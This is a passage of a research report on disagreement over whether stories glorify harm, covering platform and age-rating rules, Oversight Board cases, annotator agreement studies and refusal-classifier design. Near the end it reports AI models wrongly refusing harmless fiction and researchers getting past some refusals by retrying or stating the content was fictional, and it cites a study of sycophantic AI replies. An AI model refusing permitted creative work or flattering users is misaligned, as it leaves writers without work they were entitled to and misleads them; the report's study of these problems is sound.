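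Showing annotators whole stories might raise agreement because they would see the ending, or lower it because they would have more to interpret. Fatigue might also lower it, as it probably did with the long Wattpad excerpts. A few simple plot questions would identify readers who had stopped paying attention, and asking some readers again a month later would show whether their verdicts were stable.

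If attentive readers still disagreed after reading the whole story and applying the detailed rule, and each repeated their answers a month later, poor wording could be part of the reason, since a better rule might exist. But if several carefully written rules all left readers divided over the same stories, the disagreement would more likely come from the stories and their readers than from the question.

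## How moderation and rating systems apply rules against glorification

Social media moderators, booksellers and age raters already judge stories under written rules that use words such as "glorify" and "promote". Unlike an annotator's judgment in an experiment, their decisions can get someone's work removed or given an adult rating. Some of these rules explain much more than others.

### The wording of current rules

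The most detailed definition is in Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, the policy on terrorists, hate groups, criminal organisations and mass murderers for Facebook and Instagram. A post counts as glorification if it does any of three things:

- claims that the group's violence or hate has a justification that makes it acceptable or reasonable
- describes or celebrates the violence or hate as an achievement
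- expresses a wish to join the group or to be the attacker

The first part of Meta's definition of "glorification" is endorsement as the first section defined it, so Meta's term covers both ideas. Each part has an example, such as "Hitler did nothing wrong" for the first.

The examples help less with hard cases. Meta classes "Hizbul Mujahideen is winning the war for a free and independent Kashmir" as glorification, but it classes a remark that Al Qaeda is less of a threat than ISIS as neutral discussion. Both sentences assess how strong a violent group is. The first sounds approving mainly because of the words "free and independent", which a reader could also read as describing the group's goal.

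Meta's policy has no exemption for fiction. It allows satire if the writer satirises the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else, to mock or criticise them. A novelist who posts a scene where a likeable character defends a real terrorist group may be neither mocking nor criticising that defence. Meta also removes a post when the user's intention is unclear, so a moderator's uncertainty counts against the writer. The bank robber from the first section would be allowed only because the policy is limited to groups, people, events and ideologies Meta has designated.

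Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for books are much shorter. Amazon refuses books that glorify rape or paedophilia, promote the abuse or sexual exploitation of children, or advocate terrorism. The guidelines give no definitions or examples and make no exception for novels. Murder isn't on the list, but Amazon also refuses other material it considers "inappropriate or offensive", so an author can't rely on the list to know what is allowed. Its policy for other products, set out in a statement on controversial products, is broader and bans items that "promote, incite, or glorify" hatred or violence.

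Fiction platforms sometimes restrict content whether or not the story approves of it. Episode, an app for interactive stories, objects to content that "promotes or depicts excessive violence", so a story that condemns torture can break the rule by showing too much of it. Its rule on suicide, self-harm and abuse covers content that promotes them. In a forum post, Episode told its writers that many scenarios depend heavily on context and need review story by story. Wattpad's *Upgrading our moderation capabilities* announces a rule for teen fiction that bans any depiction of sexual acts involving characters under 18. By contrast, JanitorAI, a role-play site, removes cannibalism "framed as desirable or aspirational in a realistic context", which requires a judgment very similar to deciding whether the content glorifies it.

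Age raters use the word "glamorise". PEGI, the rating system for video games in most of Europe, gives an 18 to games that glamorise illegal drugs or simulated gambling, but its *What do the labels mean?* doesn't define the word. *A guide to drugs*, from the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), explains it by example. It says that a film might glamorise drugs by associating them with success or sex, and that such a film is likely to need an 18 unless it has "a clearly aversive counterbalance".

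At the *Madame Bovary* trial, Pinard argued that a moral ending could not excuse the scenes before it. Under the BBFC's approach it sometimes can, but examiners still have to decide whether the counterbalance is clear enough.

| Rule | Word used | Defined? | Examples? | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, dangerous organisations | Glorification | Yes, in three parts | Yes | No exemption, but allows satire |
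| Amazon, books | Promotes, glorifies, advocates | No | No | No exemption |
| PEGI, guide to labels | Glamorisation | No | No | Covers games, including fictional ones |
| BBFC, drugs | Glamorised | By example only | Yes | Covers films, including fictional ones |

### "Praise" and "glorification"

Meta used to ban "praise" of the groups on its list of dangerous organisations. The Intercept (2023) reported that the company had replaced this with a ban on "glorification" and given users more room for social and political discussion. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* says people had criticised the old definition of "praise" as too broad. The advertising version of Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* still uses "praise".

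Some of the pressure for clearer wording came from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. In 2021, in a case about a quotation attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, the Board asked Meta to explain "praise", "support" and "representation" and give examples. After Meta changed the wording to "glorification", the Board still recommended, in a case summarised in Meta's *Posts displaying South Africa's apartheid-era flag*, giving reviewers more examples from around the world of what counts as glorifying a hateful ideology.

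Meta had tried a much more precise rule for the Arabic word "shaheed", removing posts that used it to refer to anyone on its list. The word is often translated as "martyr", but it has several meanings and can honour people who died unexpectedly. Moderators could apply the rule very consistently because they only had to recognise the word and the name. But the rule also removed posts that didn't praise anyone's violence, and the Board found it overly broad, as Meta acknowledges in its account of the case.

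In British law, by contrast, glorification includes "any form of praise or celebration" (Terrorism Act 2006, section 20). Calling a terrorist leader a devoted father is praise, so it could be glorification under the Act, but it doesn't fit any of the three parts of Meta's definition. Two annotators using these different definitions could agree on what the post means but disagree on whether it is glorification.

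Section 1 of the Act makes it an offence to publish a statement that people are likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. A glorifying statement counts only if its audience could reasonably infer that they should copy the conduct "in existing circumstances". The publisher must also intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so. If the prosecution can't prove intent, the publisher has a defence if it was clear from the circumstances that the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement. A novelist with a terrorist narrator might rely on that defence, and a court would then have to decide how clearly the book separates the narrator's opinions from the author's.

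While the bill was before Parliament, its Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that "glorification" was too vague for a criminal offence. Critics also feared that the law would catch people who admired past armed struggles, such as the one against apartheid. Ministers replied that the requirement about copying the conduct dealt with this, because people who admire a historical rebellion aren't normally telling anyone to start one now. This is a good answer to the worry about history, but the requirement narrows the offence more than it clarifies "glorification", and people can also disagree about what an audience would infer.

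### The wampum belt

The Oversight Board publishes decisions that record who judged a post, in what order and why. Its *Wampum belt* decision is the most useful one on the difference between showing a harm and condemning it.

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The belt depicted the story of the unmarked graves discovered that year at a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada. It was titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase that summed up the policy behind such schools. The artist explained each image, apologised for any pain to survivors and said the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

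Two of Meta's classifiers flagged the post the next day. One analysed the content and was not very confident that it broke the rules. The other predicted a large audience, so the system sent the post to a human reviewer, who judged it to be hate speech and removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer agreed with the first. When the Board took up the case, Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the post. The Board found the post "unambiguously not hate speech".

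The reviewers had to decide whether the post was hate speech, not whether the belt glorified anything. The policy allows people to quote hate speech to condemn it, so the reviewers had to judge whether the work was a critique. That makes the case closer to this report's subject than most of the annotation studies.

Meta and the Board agreed on the outcome but not entirely on how a reviewer should have reached it. Meta relied on the artist's statement of purpose. The Board thought the pictures, the quotation marks around the title, the sympathy for the victims and the comments underneath made the belt's meaning clear without that statement. This difference matters for fiction because a story seldom comes with a statement that its author disapproves of what the villain does.

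Under their internal guidance, moderators were to lean towards removal if the user's intent was unclear, and even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough to keep a post up. The Board knew of no guidance on judging intent in art that quotes hateful language. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Board suggested they may have known less about the history of Indigenous people in North America. Nobody could check this explanation, because Meta's moderators don't record their reasons.

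The two reviewers agreed. The second didn't know that the first had removed the post, so a researcher could have counted their verdicts as independent labels. The company later said both were wrong. The case illustrates Artstein and Poesio's warning that observers can share a mistake.

### The drill track

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) concerns a work that is harder to judge. Drill is a kind of rap in which performers describe violence between local gangs in the first person, often mixing fact with invention. In January 2022, an Instagram account that promotes British music posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS). The Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review the track because they feared it could provoke revenge attacks, and four decisions followed.

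| Who decided | Verdict | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's specialists | Remove | The clip and background from the police |
| An ordinary reviewer, on appeal | Restore | The clip without that background |
| Meta's specialists, after a second police request | Remove | The clip and background from the police |
| The Oversight Board | Restore | Two outside analyses of the lyrics, the first police request and Meta's reasons |

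The appeal reached the ordinary reviewer through human error. Meta lets only its specialists decide whether a post contains a "veiled threat", which was the ground for removing this one. The reviewer had less information and was applying a narrower set of rules, so the first two verdicts don't show two people answering the same question differently.

Meta and the Board both thought the lyrics referred to a gang shooting in 2017, but they translated the slang differently. Meta took "mash" to mean "cannabis" and "bun" to mean "high", while the Board's experts took them to mean "gun" and "shot". The Board therefore found more violence in these words than Meta did, yet it wanted the clip restored.

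Meta and the Board disagreed instead about how seriously to take the violence in the lyrics. Meta had treated the police's view as confirmation that the lyrics could be threatening. The Board wanted specific evidence, such as a complaint from the supposed target or earlier lyrics that had led to attacks. It pointed out that boasting is a convention of drill and that the shooting was five years old. Readers of the lyrics labelled "rap" or "country" also had to decide how seriously to take what they read.

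The Board's decision was about a veiled threat, which is different from glorification, so it doesn't settle whether the track glorified violence. A song can celebrate an old shooting without threatening anybody, and a real threat can appear in a grim, regretful song. Meta's policy on threats had no explicit exception for art, and the company told the Board that it tends to remove creative work that might contribute to violence. The Board wanted Meta to give more weight to the artistic context, but accepted that "reasonable people might differ" about the clip.

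### Missing context and missing rules

Some verdicts differ because moderators didn't see the whole work. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a poem that a user posted on Instagram as a series of images. Moderators looked at only one image, which contained slurs, and removed it. The Board overturned the decision and asked Meta to show moderators every image in such a post. The fuller text seems to have resolved the disagreement here, unlike in the *Madame Bovary* trial.

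Moderators can also miss obvious approval of harm. Meta's *Fictional Assault on Gay Couple* (2023) describes a video, apparently scripted and acted, in which a group of people beat and kick a gay couple. The video, which a user posted in 2023, ends with the words "Do your part this pride month". Meta left it up until the Oversight Board brought a user's appeal to its attention, then removed it as hate speech. Although the scene was fictional, its closing words were an instruction to viewers to copy it, so few readers would call the case borderline.

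Sometimes the rules don't cover a work's attitude toward harm. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2024) concerns a post that mocked a target of such violence. Meta eventually removed the post as bullying. The Board noticed that Meta's rules seemed to permit posts that praise, justify, celebrate or mock gender-based violence if nobody could identify the victim or if the picture showed a fictional character. The harassment rule in the study of Scratch projects has the same gap.

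### Questionnaires for age ratings

Kijkwijzer, the Dutch rating system for films and television, uses a questionnaire instead of asking coders for an overall judgment of which age a production suits. A coder who works for the broadcaster or distributor answers questions about the production's content, and a computer program turns the answers into an age rating and warning symbols.

NICAM, the Dutch institute that runs Kijkwijzer, also administered PEGI's ratings of video games by a similar method. PEGI's *Handbook for Coders & Contacts* (2008) contains the questions used at the time, with explanatory notes. A publisher's employee answered yes or no, starting with the questions for the 18+ category and working down. The first category with a "yes" determined the rating.

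Two of the questions still used the word "glamorisation", with very different explanations:

- **Illegal drugs (18+):** the user succeeds after taking them, for instance by winning the game, getting the girl or killing the enemy.
- **Crime (16+):** the depiction could encourage the player to think that "crime pays" or has no negative repercussions.

A coder can answer the question about drugs largely from the plot, so two coders should often agree. But the question will misclassify some stories. Suppose a detective takes heroin, solves his case and dies of an overdose in the last scene. The literal answer is "yes", because he succeeded after taking the drug. The BBFC allows for a counterbalance, so its examiner could consider his death, but would have to make a more difficult judgment.

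The question about crime is less precise, because it depends on what a player might conclude. If the bank robber's story were a game, a coder would see that he keeps the money and eats oysters, but also that the cashier cries. The explanation doesn't make clear whether harm to a victim counts as a negative repercussion.

Because publishers also have an interest in a low rating, NICAM or its British agent examined a game before release if the publisher's answers pointed to 12+ or above. Games whose answers pointed to 3+ or 7+ didn't get this check, so a wrong "no" could go unnoticed more easily than a wrong "yes".

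A recent dispute over the card game *Balatro* shows how far a rating can move when the criteria are too coarse. The game is based on poker hands, but players can't spend or win real money. WN Hub's *The Pan European Game Information (PEGI) is set to reevaluate its policy* (2025) reports that its rating first went from 3 to 18. PEGI's stated reason was "prominent gambling imagery". TechRadar's *Balatro has had its PEGI 18 age rating overturned following appeal* reports that PEGI's Complaints Board lowered the rating to 12 after the publisher appealed.

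Ask About Games' *Content descriptors* explains that the gambling label is meant for games that teach or glamorise gambling, not for games in which it is simply part of the story. *Balatro* teaches players the hands of poker, though in a game far removed from a casino. The dispute was about what the label should cover, so better criteria could settle it.

PEGI promised more detailed criteria to separate fantastical games from realistic casino simulations. Reed Smith, a law firm, noted in 2026 that PEGI did not appear to have published these criteria. In June of that year, PEGI (2026) introduced new criteria for features such as paid random items and daily login rewards, which coders can check for without judging whether a game makes anything look attractive.

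### Comparing raters with each other and with the public

Rating boards often give the same game different ratings, but this is weak evidence that their staff interpret it differently. TechRadar's *The secret world of video game age ratings and banning games* describes how publishers of digital games fill in one questionnaire that covers the criteria of all the participating boards. If a game gets a 12 in one region and a 16 in another, the boards have applied different rules to one person's answers. Identical ratings don't show agreement between readers either, since the person who filled in the questionnaire may be the only one who judged the content.

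In a fair comparison, coders from several boards would play the same games and answer the same questions separately. Researchers could then work out how much of the difference in ratings comes from the coders' answers and how much from the rules that turn those answers into age ratings.

The BBFC asked 12,000 people across the UK about its standards in 2023. Its *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* reports broad support for how it classifies violence, along with more concern about violence at every age rating. Support for the general approach doesn't show how often parents would choose the same rating for a particular film. A parent might agree that glamorised drug use belongs at 18 and still think that a film the BBFC passed at 15 glamorises drugs.

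### Appeals and rates of disagreement

Appeal records are good evidence that a particular kind of dispute exists. They also include details that an agreement score leaves out, such as what each person saw and which rule they applied. But they can't show how common such disputes are, because someone has chosen the cases.

An appeals body that picks difficult cases could have the same reversal rate even if reviewers disagreed ten times as often. Suppose moderators decide on a million stories, and two reviewers would disagree about 20,000 of them. The appeals body picks 50 difficult cases and overturns 40, a reversal rate of 80%. If the reviewers would instead disagree about 200,000 stories, the body could still pick 50 difficult cases and overturn 40.

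The way disputes are selected can also determine which kinds of work look controversial. In corrected figures given to the Board, the Metropolitan Police reported making 992 requests for social media and streaming companies to review or remove music in the year to May 2022. All the requests involved drill, and the police reported 879 removals. A researcher who studied just the disputes that began with these requests would find only drill, even if other genres had equally violent lyrics. The removals also don't show that the companies' reviewers shared the police's reading, since they may have deferred to it.

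Platforms can measure disagreement better than outsiders can, but only if they collect the right data. At the time of the wampum belt decision, Meta measured how accurately it enforced its hate speech policy overall, but not how well reviewers recognised posts that condemned hate speech. A system that is right 98% of the time could still get half of those posts wrong if they were rare. Reviewers marked each post only as violating or not violating and didn't note when an exception applied, so Meta couldn't automatically gather a sample of posts condemning hate speech.

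The Oversight Board asked Meta to study the accuracy of its exceptions for art and condemnation, and later reported in *Political Korean Poem* (2024) that Meta had done so. Accuracy here usually means agreement with a company's expert reviewers, but experts can also disagree about a difficult work.

A platform could measure disagreement between reviewers by giving two or more of them the same random sample of stories, whether or not anyone had complained. Each reviewer would record a verdict, any exception that applied, and a short reason. The Board has suggested telling second reviewers that a user contests the first decision, which might make them more careful. For this measurement, however, the platform should not tell them about the first decision, as Meta did not in the wampum belt case, so that their verdicts are independent.

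## What disputed labels do to a refusal classifier

A refusal classifier applies what it learned to every request it receives, so disagreement among the people who labelled its training examples can affect thousands of writers. Developers usually reduce each example's labels to a single answer before training, often by majority vote, so the model gets no information about how much the labellers disagreed.

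### Agreement on AI safety labels

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students label borderline AI prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset. An earlier set of classifiers had given these prompts a 35–65% probability of being harmful. For each prompt, a student wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and picked one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, agreement (κ) was 0.55 after the researchers merged the four labels into "safe" and "harmful". That figure covers both fictional and non-fictional prompts.

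Some of the prompts asked for fiction or role-play. One that cast the AI as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and asked for tips on aiming in a video game was labelled "completely safe". A request for a comedy sketch that seems to be about refugees but uses "misdirection" was labelled "uncertain harmful". The students were judging the user's goal, which helps to catch people who use a story as cover for getting dangerous instructions. This helps less with glorification, because a novelist who wants a scene that celebrates a robbery and one who wants a scene that condemns it have the same goal of getting a robbery scene.

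The students' labels differed from the dataset's original labels on 27.5% of prompts, in both directions. Yet training a model on the students' labels rather than the originals raised its average F1 only from 0.800 to 0.811. A developer looking only at that score could barely tell which labels the model was trained on.

Most of the prompts (1,050 of 1,275) had a label from just one student, and each student labelled a different part of the borderline range. If one student was unusually strict, the model would learn that student's standard as if it were a property of the prompts in that part of the range.

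Language models used in place of human annotators also disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label AI replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. The replies came from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the replies. The models included GPT-4o and some small Qwen models, all well behind current ones, so newer models might agree more.

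Classifiers built specifically for safety do not agree much better. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three of them to judge AI answers to harmful questions. LlamaGuard and WildGuard agreed at a κ of 0.66, but their agreement with ShieldGemma was only 0.48 and 0.47. The paper's overall κ of 0.56 also includes a fourth judgment, on whether the answer was accurate, so it does not measure agreement about safety alone.

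The three classifiers each flagged between 14% and 20% of the answers overall, but they flagged different ones. ShieldGemma flagged 26% of the answers about assault and 0.2% of those about fraud, while LlamaGuard flagged 8% of the assault answers and 15% of the fraud answers. Two developers using different classifiers could therefore report similar refusal rates while refusing different users. The benchmark leaves out requests to write harmful content, so it can't show how the classifiers would treat stories.

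The study closest to the question of endorsement concerns flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked two trained students whether 800 AI replies affirmed something the user had done or planned to do. The students labelled each reply as explicitly affirming, implicitly affirming, neutral or non-affirming. They agreed on only 49% of the replies (κ = 0.31), and most disagreements were over whether a reply was implicitly affirming or neutral. When the researchers considered only the explicitly affirming and non-affirming labels, agreement rose to 84.4% (κ = 0.67).

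But the higher score leaves out the two categories that caused the most trouble, implicitly affirming and neutral. Together they made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to general advice questions.

For fiction, the lower score is probably the better guide. An AI giving advice can tell the user outright that he did the right thing, but approval in a story is rarely explicit. No sentence in the bank robber's story says that the work approves of the robbery. A classifier trained only on explicit approval might recognise propaganda well and still be unreliable on the stories that readers disagree about.

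### Safety labels that use "glorify"

None of those four studies included a question about glorification, but some classifiers and benchmarks have a label for it. *ProGuard* (2025), a safeguard for text and images, defines violence as content that "promotes or glorifies violence" or celebrates people's suffering or humiliation. It has a separate label for graphic violence. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, has a category called "Incitement/glorification" that covers praise for violent acts and the people who commit them. The category allows writers to analyse historical events "with clear non-endorsement and context". A deadpan satire like the film about the murderous sheriff would have trouble meeting that standard because its disapproval is never explicit.

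*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) illustrates glorified violence with a montage of real street fights or torture set to music. This example is easy to recognise but gives little help in deciding whether a novel glorifies violence.

Two papers describe the violence category of OpenAI's moderation tool differently. *LionGuard 2* (2025) summarises it as violent content "glorifying suffering". *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), which compares 17 sets of safety categories, gives the definition as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Annotators would probably apply the second definition more consistently, but it covers nearly every murder mystery.

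*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) considers attitude but doesn't label it separately. It rates AI replies from 0 (safe) to 4, using criteria that include whether the reply warns against the harm, stays neutral or supports it. The rating also reflects how graphic the reply is and how many people the harm could affect. A gory condemnation and a mild endorsement could therefore get the same rating.

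### A worked example with 1,000 stories

An invented example shows what disagreement does to a classifier. A developer wants to block stories that glorify crime and has 1,000 stories of three kinds:

| Group | Stories | Share of annotators who would flag each one | Flags from a typical annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Disputed | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Mostly harmless | 700 | 5% | 35 |

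A typical annotator flags 225 stories. The chance that two annotators agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for a clear story, 0.50 for a disputed one and 0.905 for a mostly harmless one, which averages 0.8155 over the whole collection. Chance agreement is 0.225² + 0.775² = 0.651, so

κ = (0.8155 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) ≈ 0.47

This is a little below the students' agreement on borderline prompts and about the same as ShieldGemma's agreement with the other two classifiers.

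Suppose a classifier gives everyone the same answer about each story. To match as many annotators as possible, it should flag the 100 clear stories, matching 90% of annotators, and pass the 700 mostly harmless ones, matching 95%. On the 200 disputed stories, it matches half the annotators whether it flags or passes them. It can therefore match a randomly chosen annotator at most 85.5% of the time, or (90 + 100 + 665) / 1,000.

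This ceiling is higher than the 81.6% agreement between two annotators. A model that always gives the more common answer can match annotators more often than they match each other, because an individual annotator sometimes gives the rarer one. A classifier that exceeds human agreement is therefore not necessarily better than people at interpreting the stories.

The developer still has to decide what to do with the disputed stories. In the table below, precision is the share of blocked stories that a typical annotator would also flag, and recall is the share of that annotator's flagged stories that the classifier blocks.

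| Classifier blocks | Stories blocked | Precision | Recall | Match with a random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stories only | 100 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 85.5% |
| Clear and disputed stories | 300 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 85.5% |

The second classifier refuses three times as many stories as the first, but the two are equally accurate, so the developer can't use accuracy to choose between them. The second has a higher F1, which combines precision and recall (0.72 against 0.55). A developer who picks the model with the best F1 would triple the refusals without having decided that refusing more was better.

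The choice should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the share of annotators who would flag a story, *b* the cost of blocking a harmless story and *m* the cost of missing a glorifying one. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, which means when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *m*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and blocking the disputed stories is as good a choice as allowing them. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a miss, the cut-off rises to about 0.67 and the disputed stories are allowed. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the cut-off falls to 0.25 and they are all blocked. Annotators' labels can help to estimate *p*, but not *b* or *m*.

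### What a majority vote hides

The developer doesn't know the true shares and has to estimate them from a few annotators. Suppose three people label each story. The number of votes needed for a positive label then has a large effect:

| Votes needed | Stories labelled as glorifying crime | Clear | Disputed | Mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 375 | 100 | 175 | 100 |
| Two | 202 | 97 | 100 | 5 |
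| Three | 98 | 73 | 25 | 0 |

A classifier that learned to reproduce these labels would refuse roughly 37%, 20% or 10% of similar requests, depending on the vote threshold. The fan fiction warnings had a similarly wide range, from 46% to 9%.

With a majority vote, 104 of the 202 positive labels come from a two-to-one split. Once the developer records the result, they look exactly like the 98 unanimous ones. If three new people labelled every story, about 116 majority labels would change, 100 of them in the disputed group. Whether the classifier learns that a given disputed story glorifies crime would therefore depend on which panel labelled it. The classifier might memorise these chance labels, or it might give all the disputed stories a middling score, so that a small change in the refusal threshold could block or release all 200.

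More data wouldn't remove the ceiling. The classifier would get better at recognising which stories are disputed, but half the annotators would still disagree with its answer on those stories. More annotators per story would make the labels more consistent. If 60% of people would flag a story, a majority vote of three annotators flags it 65% of the time and a majority vote of 101 flags it about 98% of the time, but the other 40% of people would still disagree with the label.

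Asking annotators a clearer question or showing them more of the text might change their answers and raise the ceiling, as the detailed guidelines did in the Twitter experiment.

Real annotators' labels would probably be less stable than this example suggests, because it assumes that annotators vote independently and are equally strict. A panel with two strict members would change many labels in the same direction. The group sizes are also guesses, since nobody has measured how many stories of each kind an AI system receives.

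### Why test scores can look too good

A classifier that reproduced every three-person majority label in the example would get a perfect score on a standard test, but it would match a new annotator only about 85% of the time. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of gap in real data, including 1.8 million online comments that annotators had rated as toxic or not.

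The researchers first estimated how often people contradict themselves, using about 100,000 repeat ratings of the same comments by the same annotators. This let them separate stable opinions from slips. For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, for example, they estimated that 54% of the ratings were stable "toxic" opinions, 28% were stable "not toxic" opinions and 18% were unstable. They then compared the classifier's answers with each annotator's stable opinion instead of the combined label.

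The best published model for this task had a ROC AUC of 0.95, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. After the correction, a hypothetical classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly had a ROC AUC of only 0.73, with precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.49. A real model that Gordon and colleagues tested fell from 0.97 to 0.73, so it was almost as good as the hypothetical perfect one.

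The correction made little difference where people mostly agree. The perfect classifier still reached 99.7% accuracy on a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence, but it reached 79.5% on age-style ratings of adult content on web pages.

A perfect classifier's score depends on the annotators, so it would be the same today even though language models have improved enormously since 2021. The figures are rough because the method relies on assumptions about how people make slips. In a check on comments that the same person had rated at least three times, the method closed only about 27% of the gap between the standard accuracy score and the ideal one.

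### Soft labels

A developer can train the model on the share of annotators who chose each answer, which researchers call a soft label, instead of on the majority verdict. A story that split annotators evenly would have a target of 0.5, and the model would learn that people disagree about it. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so good soft labels need more annotators per story, which costs more. Even with soft labels, the system must either write the story or refuse.

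The best recent test of these methods is a competition called Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets. In the most relevant dataset, annotators judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. A reader who misses the irony in a story may take mockery for approval, but the annotators did not judge whether the replies approved of anything.

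The best system was only moderately better at predicting how annotators would divide over irony than a baseline that always predicted the most frequent division in the training data. Its average distance from the real division was 0.422, where 0 is perfect, and the baseline's was 0.518.

A developer can't assume that an ordinary classifier's confidence score reflects the share of people who would object. Yin and colleagues found that moderation models' confidence that a reply was unsafe was only weakly related to the reply's severity. They didn't test whether confidence was related to the share of people who objected.

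### Predicting each annotator

A classifier could exceed the 85.5% ceiling if its input identified the annotator whose label it had to predict. Suppose the same half of the annotators flags all 200 disputed stories in the example. A classifier given the half each annotator belongs to could match that annotator's labels 95.5% of the time. If a new random half flagged each story instead, identifying the annotator would not improve accuracy.

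In the competition, teams also predicted individual answers. For irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, against 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the large number of annotators (506) made the task hard. Results were much better on two small datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained their answers. On one, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the error fell from 0.345 to 0.124.

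A person's earlier answers seem to be more useful than their age or gender for predicting how they will label a text. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information barely helped. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also had language models predict each annotator's labels from examples, then combined the predictions into soft labels that were competitive with those of other teams.

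All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well these systems predict the judgments of new people. An AI writing tool would first have to collect judgments from each new user. Even then, predicting a user's opinion accurately wouldn't settle what the tool should write, because someone who enjoys stories that glorify murder may not think they glorify it.

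### Choosing whose judgment counts

In a majority vote, the largest group among the annotators a developer happened to recruit decides the label. Oesterling and colleagues studied the views this leaves out, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They trained simple models to imitate individual annotators and demographic groups. For most groups, they found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not.

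They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that the system takes every group's objections into account. That could be sensible for dangerous advice, but it has a drawback for fiction, because adding a group's rules can only increase refusals.

The method also assumes that nothing in a text can count as evidence that it is safe. This is reasonable for a reply about weapons, which doesn't become safer by mentioning food, but it suits glorification poorly, because a final chapter told by a robbery victim may be the best evidence that the book condemns the robber.

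A developer could instead choose a panel to suit the product, for example regular readers of crime fiction for a novelist's writing tool, or parents and teachers for a children's app. The two tools would refuse different stories, and each developer would have to defend its choice of panel. A developer that takes a majority vote of whoever is available is also choosing a panel, though less deliberately.

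### Abstaining or asking the user

A classifier can also pass disputed stories to a person or another system. If it did this with the 200 disputed stories in the example, it would match a random annotator on 94.4% of the remaining 800. But one request in five would have to wait for review, and the reviewer would still have to judge stories that annotators disagree about.

Asking users what they intend may work better for a request than for a finished story. Before a story exists, the user's intentions are the best evidence of what it will convey, whereas a novelist's intentions can't settle what a published book conveys, as the *Madame Bovary* trial showed. If the AI asks how readers should feel about the robber by the end, the answer can also help it write a better scene. However, some users will lie, and others will resent having to justify a request for a murder mystery.

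*Beyond Compliance* (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted when an AI refused harmless requests, either immediately or after asking questions, to find out whether refusals could add useful friction to the writing process. It deliberately used requests that AI systems don't normally refuse, so it can't show how a crime writer would react to questions about a violent scene.

### Expert decisions

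Experts can settle disputed labels, and a developer can save the experts' time by sending them only the hard cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a way to do this with transcripts of tutoring sessions. Several models label the tutors' remarks, and experts use the models' disagreements to revise the written labelling instructions. A better instruction can settle many future cases, not only the one that a corrected label would settle. However, experts never see the mistakes that all the models share, so if every model took the sheriff satire literally, its label would go unchecked.

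Expert labels can also hide a gap in the rule. In the chatbot study, some annotators flagged replies that changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said, though experts had labelled these replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues thought the annotators had a point, because the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough. Other disagreements in the same data came from annotators mistakenly judging the user's message as well as the AI's reply. A developer should correct those mistakes, but needs to decide whether the policy allows changing the subject before overruling the annotators who flagged it.

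### Wrongful refusals of fiction

Recent examples of AI systems refusing harmless fiction are easy to find, but they don't show how often this happens. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests AI tools on interactive story design tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts because a safety filter misclassified them as prohibited cybersecurity content. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. The researchers got past some refusals by trying again, and others only by adding that the content was fictional.

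*MMDT* (2025) showed Meta's Llama 3.2 a photograph of two people and asked for a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse. The model replied that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. When asked for a story about one person who was good at maths and one who wasn't, it responded with advice for people considering suicide.

Disputed labels are unlikely to explain these refusals, because hardly any annotator would object to a story about someone who is bad at maths. The training method may explain some errors of this kind. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models refused more harmless requests when their safety training used replies with a fixed opening sentence than when it used only explanations of the danger. This happened even when that sentence was neutral and didn't mention safety. The researchers think that repeated wording makes models more likely to associate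 refusal with particular words in a request.

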